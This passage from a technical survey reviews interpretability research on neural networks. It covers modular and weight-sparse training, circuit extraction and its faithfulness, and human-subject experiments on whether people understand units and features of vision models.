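The groups of weights that a mask picks out can be scattered through the network, so they need not form clusters in the wiring. In the arithmetic experiments, a person can state each group's function, but only because the researchers chose the function before looking for the weights that perform it. The mask doesn't explain how those weights carry out addition. For photographs, it shows only specialisation by topic. It can show that some weights are needed to recognise aeroplanes, but not what they compute.

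### Charging for long connections

Connections in a brain cost energy and space, and longer ones cost more. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, imitated this with a method called brain-inspired modular training. They gave every unit a position in space and trained the network to minimise

prediction error + λ · Σ d·|w|

where the sum runs over all connections, d is a connection's length and w is its weight. The constants count as short connections. If all lengths were equal, this would be the ordinary penalty that sets small weights to zero, as in the final step of Wong and colleagues' networks. In one experiment, the layers were two units wide and half a unit apart. A connection straight ahead then cost 0.5·|w|, and one from the left edge of a layer to the right edge of the next cost 2.5·|w|, five times as much.

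Small adjustments to the weights can leave a unit stuck far from the units it works with. The method therefore periodically swaps the positions of two units in a layer, along with their connections, if that shortens the wiring. A swap doesn't change what the network computes.

On simple formulas, the networks formed modules whose function a person can state, and some modules were a single unit. When one output depended on two of the inputs and another output on the other two, the network split into two parts. When the outputs were x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², only three units in one layer stayed active, one for each square, and the outputs shared them. So a penalty on every connection can lead to reuse, although this case was easier than the two adders because the outputs needed the same squares of the same inputs. The average squared error rose from 0.000011 to 0.000085, still tiny.

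For another task, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 59, the network formed three parallel modules. Switching off any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The three therefore seem to depend on each other, so a reader could not understand the network by studying one at a time. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters in a majority decision, but if each voter were reliable, the other two would still reach the right answer without the third. The modules also vary between training runs. Changing the starting weights by about a millionth led to quite different connections in the later layers, so a description of one network may not fit another.

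The only image task was MNIST, an easy collection, where accuracy was 98.0%, compared with 98.5% for ordinary training, which means a third more errors. The wiring became much sparser. Most weights in the middle layer were negative, which suggests that its units respond to a mismatch with a pattern, and the outputs for 1 and 7 ended up next to each other, but neither observation identifies a module with a describable job. Liu and colleagues describe all their tasks as small-scale toy problems and leave open whether the method works on larger ones. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the approach to programs that learn by trial and reward, and adds ways to extract the modules without relying on visual inspection.

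### Clusters without extra specialisation

A more direct method is to draw the clusters first and penalise connections between them. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, did this with small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the 2025 version, the measure of clusterability is

C = (sum of w² inside clusters) / (sum of all w² in the layer)

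and training minimises

prediction error − λ · C

The CIFAR-10 network had one convolutional layer followed by layers of 64 units, each of which the researchers divided into four clusters of 16. Training raised C to 0.99, so the clusters were almost completely separate. In the 2025 experiments, an arbitrary division into equal blocks worked as well as one calculated to find natural clusters. Clusters in the wiring are therefore easy to produce, and their presence is weak evidence that the task has parts.

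Golechha and colleagues report that the clustered networks performed about as well as ordinary ones, with over 95% accuracy on every CIFAR-10 class. They do not say that they measured this accuracy on test images, and they probably didn't, because the best ResNet in Farvardin and Chapman's comparison reached only 94.9% overall. A later test of the method on ImageNet-100 gives a clearer comparison, with 57.7% accuracy for the clustered network and 58.8% for the same network without clustering.

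The main benefit of clustering was smaller circuits. For each class, the researchers kept removing weights as long as the network could still recognise that class, and called what remained its effective circuit. These circuits had on average 61.25% more weights in ordinary networks than in clustered ones, ranging from 33% more for aeroplanes to 90% more for dogs.

Golechha and colleagues argue that this reflects a real reorganisation, because the penalised connections make up only 0.37% of the network's 271,424 weights. The argument is weaker than it looks, since the circuits contain at most about 1% of the weights. The 0.37% figure also seems too low, because four clusters of 16 in a 64 by 64 layer leave 3,072 weights between clusters. That is 1.1% of the network, more than a whole circuit. Some of the reduction in circuit size may therefore come from the missing connections rather than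 from reorganisation. A circuit with 1% of the network's weights would still have about 2,700, nearly three times as many as the petal detector that nobody could read.

The 2024 paper also claimed that the clusters specialised by class. One cluster could recognise trucks with the other three switched off, and the network could not recognise trucks without it. The 2025 version added the comparison this claim needed. The researchers divided ordinary networks into arbitrary blocks, switched those on and off in the same way, and found that the blocks specialised too. This fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that ordinary training already produces weights for single classes. Golechha and colleagues withdrew the 2024 paper in July 2025.

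A 2025 paper found no better specialisation in language models. A version of Gemma trained to form clusters did worse on chemistry questions than an ordinary version, and hardly any of its clusters specialised in a type of question. The paper concludes that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". The researchers suggest that they may have been working at the wrong level of detail.

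### Modules that compete for each picture

Training could aim for specialisation directly if clusters in the wiring don't produce it. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) leave the weights unrestricted and control which units are active for each picture. They divide one layer of 512 units into modules, usually four. For each picture, the network keeps the module with the strongest total response on and sets the outputs of the others to zero.

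Left alone, this competition tends to collapse. A module that starts out slightly stronger wins more pictures, learns from them and becomes stronger still, until it handles everything. The researchers prevent this with an extra term in training. They first convert the modules' responses to a picture into probabilities q that add up to 1. The extra term is

average of H(q) − H(average of q)

where H is entropy, which is 0 if one module has all the probability and highest if all are equally likely. With four modules, the highest value is about 1.39. If every picture strongly favours one module and the pictures are spread evenly, the term is close to 0 − 1.39 = −1.39, the best possible score. If every picture favours the same module, it is 0 − 0 = 0. If no picture favours any module, it is 1.39 − 1.39 = 0. Training therefore rewards clear choices and an even division of the work, without telling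 the modules which classes belong together.

On ImageNet-100, the network scored 57.8% with four competing modules and 58.8% without any. Rossigneux and Haroun also compared the method with a mixture of experts, in which a separately trained router chooses the module. Large AI models often use this arrangement to save computation. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, how much the choice of module reveals about the class, converted to bits. The maximum is 2 bits for four modules, 3 for eight and 4 for sixteen.

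| Modules | Clustering loss | Learned router | Sparse competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.9% (0.07) | 57.6% (0.72) | 57.9% (0.92) |
| 8 | 58.7% (0.09) | 55.5% (1.13) | 57.8% (1.29) |
| 16 | 57.6% (0.16) | 51.0% (1.30) | 56.8% (1.87) |

The competing modules carry much more information about the class than clusters in the wiring do, at about the same accuracy. With sixteen modules, they are 5.8 points more accurate than the learned router. The researchers built a simple router for this comparison, so the result may not hold for more carefully tuned mixtures of experts.

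All these accuracies are low because the network has only three convolutional layers. The method also worked with more accurate networks. ResNet-18 scored 76.9% with competition and 76.1% without, and a small vision transformer gained or lost 0.4 points depending on which layer was divided. Dividing an early layer reduced accuracy more than dividing a late one, perhaps because all classes depend on the early features.

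People can partly recognise how the modules divided the pictures. Some modules responded mainly to dogs or to vehicles, and classes from the same broad group shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. In separate training runs with more modules, the groups tended to be subdivisions of those found with fewer modules.

But a module with a recognisable topic could not necessarily work alone. In a control experiment, Rossigneux and Haroun used the same extra term but left all the modules on during training. The strongest module for each picture still indicated its topic, but the network became unreliable when only that module stayed on, because the other modules could do part of the work during training. Only networks trained with one active module worked well with one. These networks also depended on having just one module on. In one run, switching on all four reduced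 accuracy from 58.1% to 53.5%.

In another test, the researchers assigned each class to the module it used most. They then switched that module off to see whether accuracy fell more on the classes assigned to it than on all the others.

| Network | Layer | Loss on own classes | Loss on other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse competition | second | 22.4 points | 11.4 points | 11.0 |
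| Ordinary, in arbitrary blocks | second | 32.2 points | 21.6 points | 10.6 |
| Sparse competition | third | 27.3 points | 9.2 points | 18.2 |
| Ordinary, in arbitrary blocks | third | 19.9 points | 13.1 points | 6.8 |

In the second of the three fully connected layers, the difference is hardly larger than for arbitrary blocks of an ordinary network. The evidence for added specialisation is much stronger in the third. Clustering the wiring also produced large differences, but the modules were very unequal. In one layer, a single cluster was the main one for 86 of the 100 classes.

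Each of the four competing modules is the main one for 23 to 28 classes, but knowing that a module handles most of the dogs doesn't explain how it distinguishes a poodle from a terrier. A module with a quarter of the 512 units would have 128 units with 512 inputs each, or 65,536 incoming weights, about 68 times as many as the petal detector. The modules in Rossigneux and Haroun's preferred version overlap and can differ in size, so their boundaries are less clear than this calculation suggests.

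Dividing the work by topic may even discourage reuse. If dogs and vehicles use different modules and both need to detect a round, dark shape, each module has to learn to detect it unless an earlier layer already does. Rossigneux and Haroun hope to extend their method to whole circuits, in which chains of modules lead from the picture to the answer. So far they have divided one to three layers into modules, and in their main network, all the modules still share the convolutional layers that turn pixels into features.

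## Weight-sparse transformers: keeping one connection in a thousand

Dividing a network into modules still leaves tens of thousands of weights entering each module. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which as few as about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They removed connections in every layer, whereas Wong and colleagues had done so only in the final layer of an image classifier.

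The weight-sparse transformers predict Python code rather than classify images. The results are still relevant to image classifiers because the model chooses each next token, a short piece of text, from a fixed list of 2,048, and because its layers have the same general form as those of a vision transformer. But code is easier to explain than photographs because, like a chess position, it reaches the model as ready-made symbols.

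### Training with most weights at zero

For every token, these transformers keep a list of numbers called channels, usually 2,048 of them. Each block reads from the channels and adds its results to them. In an ordinary transformer, every unit reads from and writes to every channel, so a concept can be spread over hundreds of them. A unit with only a few connections can't read or write a concept spread that widely, which discourages superposition.

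After each training update, the program keeps a fixed share of the weights in each table, choosing the largest regardless of sign, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose it keeps two of a table's four weights, which are 0.50, −0.02, 0 and 0. If an update changes them to 0.51, −0.01, 0.03 and 0.005, the program keeps 0.51 and 0.03 and sets the other two to zero. A removed connection can therefore return, but only if a single update makes its weight larger than one of those that were nonzero before the update.

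Training starts with all the weights and usually cuts them to the final share halfway through. Gao and colleagues also keep at least four weights on each unit, so that fewer units drop out of use, and allow only a quarter of the units' outputs to be nonzero at a time. One part of the model, a table that adjusts the prediction based only on the latest token, stays dense. The table has 2,048 × 2,048 entries, or about 4.2 million, but its purpose is simple, and with it the sparse layers don't have to memorise which tokens often follow which.

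### Finding the circuit for a task

A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to perform one task. Gao and colleagues define it as a set of nodes and the edges between them. A node is a single unit, one channel inside an attention block, or a place where a block reads from or writes to one of the shared channels. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens.

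To find a circuit, they freeze the trained model and give each node a switch. A node that is switched off is stuck at its average value over the training data, so it can no longer say anything about the input at hand. A second round of training sets the switches by minimising

task loss + c · (number of nodes left on)

where c is the price of a node. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right token. Gao and colleagues look for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical p of about 86%. The result depends heavily on the settings of this search, so they run it 256 times for each task and model.

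### Closing a string

In Python, a piece of text must close with the same kind of quote mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit that chooses the closing quote mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps.

First, two units near the input respond to the opening quote. One is positive for quotes of either type, so it marks where the quote is. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Later, an attention block copies the second unit's value to the end of the text. It compares a query q from the last token with a key k from each earlier token, and gives token i a share of the attention equal to

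e^(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(q·kⱼ)

The key comes from the first unit, so it is high only at the quote. Suppose, with invented numbers, that q·k is 8 at the quote and 0 at 19 other tokens. Since e⁸ is about 2,981, the quote gets 2,981/3,000, or about 99%, of the attention. If the second unit's value is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the last token receives about +0.99 or −0.99, and the sign determines which quote the model predicts.

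The two units and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have found the mechanism by tracing the edges, without knowing the task in advance. That would be a considerable improvement over the petal detector, whose 960 weights nobody could interpret.

The description is close to what the model does but not perfect, partly because it treats the query as a constant. Fixing the query at one value for all the training data raised the loss by 0.000026, about a sixth of the increase from deleting the query. Gao and colleagues also checked what the nodes do in ordinary code. One node was positive inside double-quoted text, negative inside single-quoted text and near zero elsewhere. However, they chose it as a good example, and others were less clear-cut.

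### Counting brackets

Another task is to close a list with one square bracket, or with two if it is a list inside a list. One attention channel detects opening brackets. Its block pays equal attention to every token, so the output is the detector's average over the whole text. The model uses this average as a measure of nesting depth, and a second attention block predicts two brackets if the average exceeds a threshold.

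An average is an unreliable way to count brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the threshold is 0.07. After 20 tokens, one opening bracket gives 1/20 = 0.05 and two give 2/20 = 0.10, so the model gets both cases right. But if the nested list runs to 40 tokens, its average falls to 2/40 = 0.05, and the model should mistakenly close it with a single bracket. A stray opening bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a simple list with two brackets.

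Gao and colleagues tried both tricks on the complete, unpruned model, and both worked. The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. These results are better evidence of understanding than a tidy diagram, because the circuit led to a prediction about inputs that were not used to find it.

The diagram is a simplified version of a messier circuit, though. The six channels in the explanation have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues left out another 59 channels and units with 1,217 edges, and rescaled two values by hand to make up for omitting parts they considered redundant. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

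A third circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text. It copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and later uses the name to look up the type. Its seven attention channels have 100 edges, and the explanation is only partial. Gao and colleagues picked the three circuits because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. At that rate, one researcher would need about four working years to explain a classifier with 1,000 categories, even if every category were as easy as the quotation-mark circuit.

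### What sparsity costs

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Because the comparison holds ability fixed, it can't show a drop in accuracy. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run.

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues found that increasing the number of channels and units while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both the loss and the circuits. This gives each unit fewer connections and the model more ways to arrange them. Training on more data was less helpful, because it lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

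Much of the extra compute is due to hardware. Graphics processors get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On the H100, a common graphics processor, the circuits built for this perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the general-purpose circuits that can handle scattered weights. Training is even less efficient, because the program has to compute updates for all the weights to decide which to keep. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but they think these networks will probably never be as efficient as dense ones, and they don't propose to build leading AI systems this way.

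They also could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists this and the amount of compute required as remaining problems. The size limit may matter less for images than for language, because ResNet-50 has only 25.6 million weights. But if only one weight in a thousand were nonzero, a network with 25.6 million nonzero weights would have 25.6 billion weights in total.

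Later experiments have mostly used milder sparsity. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes transformers that choose the next step in a mathematical proof. They have about 416 million weights, with 0% to 90% held at zero. At 90%, one weight in ten remains, a hundred times the share in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

### Sparse copies of dense models

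One way to avoid this drawback would be to keep the dense model and use a sparse one to explain it. Gao and colleagues train the sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connect the two with "bridges". The bridge before each block has one part that converts the dense model's channels into the sparse model's and another that converts them back.

Training rewards accurate translation between the two models. It also rewards hybrid runs, which start in one model and switch to the other through a bridge, for giving the same predictions as the dense model. If this worked perfectly, a person could read the sparse model and know what the dense one was doing at the same point.

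The evidence so far is two small tests on four-layer models. In one, Gao and colleagues found the sparse model's channel for quote type, changed it from double to single, and carried the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to predict a single quote. In the other, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, which had a weaker effect. The tests show that some sparse channels correspond to something in the dense model, but not that the two models reach their answers by the same steps.

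Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the dense weights themselves. They approximate each table of weights W as a product of two sparse tables:

W ≈ A · B

The numbers that pass from A to B are new units, each connected to only a few inputs and outputs. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 tables in the blocks of GPT-2 Small, a language model, then trained the nonzero values a little more and got a loss of 3.44. A model they trained to be sparse from the start, also with 26.8 million nonzero weights, had a loss of 3.45 but needed 2.9 billion tokens of text, compared with 21 million for the converted one.

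They also compared circuits on four tasks, and the methods did about equally well on two. On the other two, deleting the circuit from the sparse-trained model hardly hurt its performance or even improved it, so those circuits had missed what the model relied on. The comparison differs substantially from the original experiment, since about a third of the weights were nonzero and Yan and colleagues ranked the nodes by a simpler method instead of training switches. Still, it suggests that the benefits of sparse training aren't guaranteed.

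### Whether the circuits are faithful

A circuit that performs a task might not be the one the model uses. To check, Gao and colleagues deleted the circuit and kept everything else, which badly damaged the model's performance. So their circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. They acknowledge that the circuits fail a stricter standard called causal scrubbing, which requires that a node that supposedly doesn't matter be replaceable by any value it takes on the training data, not only its average. But they argue that fixing nodes at their averages should do harm much more often than it helps, and so is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is.

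A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories and reached a less favourable conclusion. Sparse models did have smaller circuits on two tasks, and the circuits looked readable. On a third, telling questions from statements, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less. The researcher then ran four tests of whether the circuits were faithful:

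- Pruning for a nonsense task. The right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, which no model would have learned from stories. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten.
- Comparing attention. To choose the pronoun, the full model looks back from the last word to the name. One circuit for this task had no nodes for directing attention and spread it evenly over the sentence. It worked only because the nodes it had kept were silent on every word except the name.
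- Comparing single nodes. One node detected questions in the pruned model, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence had nothing to do with whether the sentence was a question.
- Trying new sentences. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", for Leo. In all the sentences used for pruning, one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time. Many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong.

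The last result is the most damaging, because the circuits had learned a rule that the model didn't follow. Anyone who relied on them would have predicted the model's behaviour wrongly.

Part of the explanation seems to be a step called layer normalisation, which divides a token's channels by their overall size. If the evidence for the right answer is 0.1 and the overall size is 10, normalisation turns the evidence into 0.01. If pruning removes most of the other nodes and the size falls to 0.2, the same 0.1 becomes 0.5, so a few nodes can have the effect that took many in the full model. When the researcher held the divisor at its original value, the circuits became much larger. They worked better on new sentences in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one.

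These results weaken the argument that using averages rarely makes a circuit look better than it is. That may be true when nodes are deleted at random, but pruning searches a huge number of combinations for one that helps. Another researcher, commenting on the replication, reported similar problems with other networks and suggested testing circuits against many random or deliberately difficult choices of which nodes to delete.

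One weakness of the replication is that it set deleted nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. The researcher acknowledged that averages might have been more faithful, though the circuit for choosing a pronoun would then have needed about 100 nodes. The researcher also pointed out that the criticism concerns pruning, not sparse training. It applies less to the bracket-counting circuit, which correctly predicted mistakes in the unpruned model. A mechanism invented by pruning would be unlikely to do that. But the factor of 16 depends on pruning for all 20 tasks, so it would need checking with a method that can't introduce mechanisms the model doesn't use.

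### Describing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study the model without pruning it. They set a single weight to zero and record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change. From those places, a language model writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. One weight, for example, mattered only at the words "import" and "from".

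To test a function, they remove the weight everywhere except where the function says it matters:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight only at the chosen places lowers the loss to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. A second test restores the weight everywhere except those places, which should recover almost nothing. A description passes if the recovery is at least 0.75 in the first test and at most 0.25 in the second, and the function picks out no more than half of the text.

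The table shows how many nonzero weights passed a test on one new piece of text, and how many passed a stricter test based on ten. The story models come from the Anthropic Fellows replication.

| Model | Weights at zero | One new text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model | about 99% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | about 98% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | none | 9.0% | 1.5% |
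| Pythia-70m, a dense language model | none | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture and training data, so they give the fairest comparison. The share of nonzero weights that passed the stricter test is about six times as high in the sparse model, although it has far fewer nonzero weights overall. The rates vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the functions, but the order of the four models stays the same. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an earlier version of the paper listed by the ICML 2026 conference, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, figures that match those from the easier test.

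Since nothing is pruned, these results are much harder to explain as an effect of the search. They support the claim that sparse training makes a model more readable, but even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no description that passed the stricter test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that most parameters in sparse models have explanations, but they count the zeros, which make up about 99% of the total and need no explanation. Some of the unexplained nonzero weights may have roles that a short function can't express, since most of the functions only check for particular words or word endings.

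A description also covers only when a weight matters, not what it does. In the code model, one unit that responds to numbers has nine incoming weights. Some of their descriptions mention one-digit numbers, and others mention two- or three-digit numbers. A reader learns a good deal about the unit from these descriptions but would still have to work out how the nine weights combine.

### Sparse weights in image models

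Researchers have trained vision transformers with sparse weights from scratch, but *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) still lists their circuits as untested. In the closest experiment so far, Zhang removed weights from a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet, then trained it for two more passes through the data to recover some of its accuracy.

Zhang looked for class circuits largely as Gao and colleagues did, but changed the method to address the criticisms from the replication. The circuits had to reproduce the model's decisions, including its mistakes, and normalisation could not amplify the nodes that remained. Zhang also trimmed the circuits from different models so that they matched their respective models equally well. The table gives the average circuit for 100 classes.

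| Weights at zero | ImageNet accuracy | Size of a class circuit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 15.0% of nodes |
| 70% | 80.4% | 15.8% of nodes |
| 90% | 61.5% | 15.8% of nodes |

Some of the first drop in accuracy comes from the extra training, since a dense network given the same training fell to 81.6%. Removing 70% of the weights therefore lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, but it did not make the circuits smaller. They contained about a third as many weights only because the whole network had lost most of its weights. When Zhang let normalisation amplify the remaining nodes, pruned circuits could look smaller than dense ones, so the flaw found in the replication can change the result.

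The network has 74,160 nodes, so a circuit for one class has about 11,000, compared with 12 for closing a string. For a sample of 20 classes in the dense network, the average circuit size ranged from 7.5% to 20.6% of the nodes, depending on how heavily Zhang penalized each node in the search. Even 7.5% is more than 5,000 nodes, far too many for a person to follow. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports class circuits in an ordinary vision transformer that keep nearly all of the accuracy with under 10% of the edges. Zhang's percentages are of nodes, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

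The large circuits do seem to be real. Removing 70% of the weights without any retraining cut the network's accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the removed weights inside the alligator circuit returned accuracy to 92%. Over all 100 classes, restoring the weights in a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

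Removing weights also made the wiring more clustered, by the same kind of measure that Filan and colleagues used, but it did not make the decisions simpler. Zhang suspects that this is because the weights were removed after training. A network that is sparse during training can organise its computation around the few connections it has, while pruning a trained network leaves a computation that was learned with all of them. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would test this.

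## Whether people understand the parts: experiments with human subjects

A class circuit with thousands of nodes is too large for a person to follow. It is less clear how small a circuit would have to be, or whether people understand even a single part of a network. In most of the projects described so far, the builders judged for themselves whether the parts were readable, or used a program to rate them. Several groups of researchers have instead given people tasks that they should do well only if they understand the part or the model.

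### Guessing what activates a unit

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested single units from nine vision networks. Participants saw nine pictures that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then decided which of two new pictures activates it more. Guessing would score 50%. More than 1,900 people took part, and about 30 judged each of the 767 units.

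People were right about 80% of the time, whichever network the unit came from. They did no better with larger networks, though sizes ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, or with networks trained on 400 million pictures instead of about one million. They also did no better with networks that were more accurate on ImageNet, where accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%. They did slightly better with GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the comparison, than with the newest designs.

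Participants did worse when the examples were artificial pictures generated to activate the unit. Wong and colleagues used such pictures, among other methods, to interpret their features. The pictures helped participants less when the network was more accurate. They helped more when a ResNet-50 had been trained to resist calculated noise, which supports Wong and colleagues' decision to take their examples from a network trained that way.

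The 80% probably overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new pictures were the most extreme the researchers could find. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme pictures, taking the stronger one from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Scores dropped sharply, and with artificial examples they fell almost to chance. Most pictures activate a unit even less, so a name that fits its strongest responses may describe little of what it contributes. Böhle and colleagues, for example, labelled units in a B-cos network by looking at each unit's 100 strongest responses.

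### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the task with DreamSim, a network trained to match people's judgments of how similar two pictures look. For each new picture q, the program computes

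Δ(q) = average similarity to the strong examples − average similarity to the weak examples

If q⁺ is the picture that really activates the unit more and q⁻ is the other one, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α·(Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻))))

where α is a constant fitted to a small sample of human answers. Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong examples and 0.30 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45. The values of Δ are then 0.30 and −0.10, which differ by 0.40. If α were 5, p would be 88%. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of pictures.

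The scores' correlation with the human results was 0.98 for the averages of whole networks and 0.80 for single units, where noise in the human answers limits the correlation to about 0.82. The researchers also used the program to choose the easiest and hardest untested units in two networks, then tested them on 236 people. As predicted, people did much better on the easy units.

The program then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet scored highest, and more accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. A ResNet-50 showed the same pattern during training. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then slowly declined as its accuracy improved. Wider layers tended to score higher, as one would expect if superposition makes units hard to read.

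A correlation of −0.5 allows many exceptions, and it describes networks mostly built for accuracy. Other measures give different results. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which checked its measures against human participants, found that interpretability was usually lower in vision transformers, but also in small and less accurate convolutional networks. Penalising dense activity improved interpretability overall.

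### Pointing at features and describing them

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the task of choosing between two pictures. They replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what activates it. People should then have been right about half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. People could still use the weakly activating examples to rule out an answer. If several of those show corn, the new picture with corn is probably the wrong choice.

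The new baselines reverse the order of two networks in the 2023 experiment. ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but measured from these baselines, ResNet-50 is 23 points above guessing and the transformer about 26. The automated score probably has the same problem, because its formula also gives a picture a higher score for being unlike the weak examples.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that people can't solve by elimination. Participants saw an artificial picture and nine photographs that strongly activate a feature, with heat maps showing where it responds. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in a short sentence. The researchers took the features from sparse autoencoders, because single units often respond to several unrelated things, and chose ones that mattered for recognising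 ImageNet classes.

The study compared four foundation models, which are networks trained on broad collections of data for many uses, with two vision transformers trained on labelled pictures. About 440 people took part, and 377 passed the quality checks. In the table, a click scores 50 if the feature's response there is average for the picture and 100 if it is the strongest. Agreement measures how similar people's descriptions of the same feature were.

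| Model | Training data | Clicks | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled pictures | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, a smaller model | labelled pictures | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | pictures and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | unlabelled pictures | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | pictures and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | unlabelled pictures | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

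All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, although CLIP and DINOv3 nearly matched the smaller ViT-S on clicks. People were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for both clicks and agreement, so their confidence is a poor guide to how well they understand a model. The low scores also raise doubts about readable classifiers built on these models, such as DINO-QPM and the concept bottleneck models that rely on CLIP.

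Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance, but six models are too few to tell a moderate relationship from none. The correlation between click scores and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, which is not statistically significant with so few models but is almost the same as the −0.5 found across 835 networks.

Two other properties did predict the click scores. The stronger predictor was locality, meaning that a feature responds to a small area of the picture instead of being spread across it (correlation 0.91). The other was how well a model matched people on broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass (correlation 0.84). Agreement on finer distinctions, such as how alike two butterflies are, did not predict the scores.

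DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, which may be why people found its features easier to understand than DINOv2's. However, with only six models, local features and ease of understanding may occur together without one causing the other. Zimmermann and colleagues had also found no reliable relationship between how concentrated a unit's response was and how well people understood it, though they compared units rather than whole models.

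### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 experiments, with 50 participants each, to test whether people could use explanations from BagNet, ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and Grad-CAM. The first three are interpretable by design, while Grad-CAM is a post-hoc method. Each BagNet feature depends on one small patch of the picture. ProtoTree is a decision tree that checks at each step whether the picture contains a particular prototype.

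In one task, people saw a network's prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct class, so guessing would score 25%. The main experiments used bird pictures, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. The last column of the table covers only pictures the network classified correctly.

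| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct class chosen from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. ProtoPNet and BagNet helped somewhat, since people using them accepted right predictions 18 to 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 5 points for Grad-CAM. When people had to choose among four classes, Grad-CAM worked better, but only if the network was right. When the network was wrong, people using Grad-CAM chose the correct class 26.4% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

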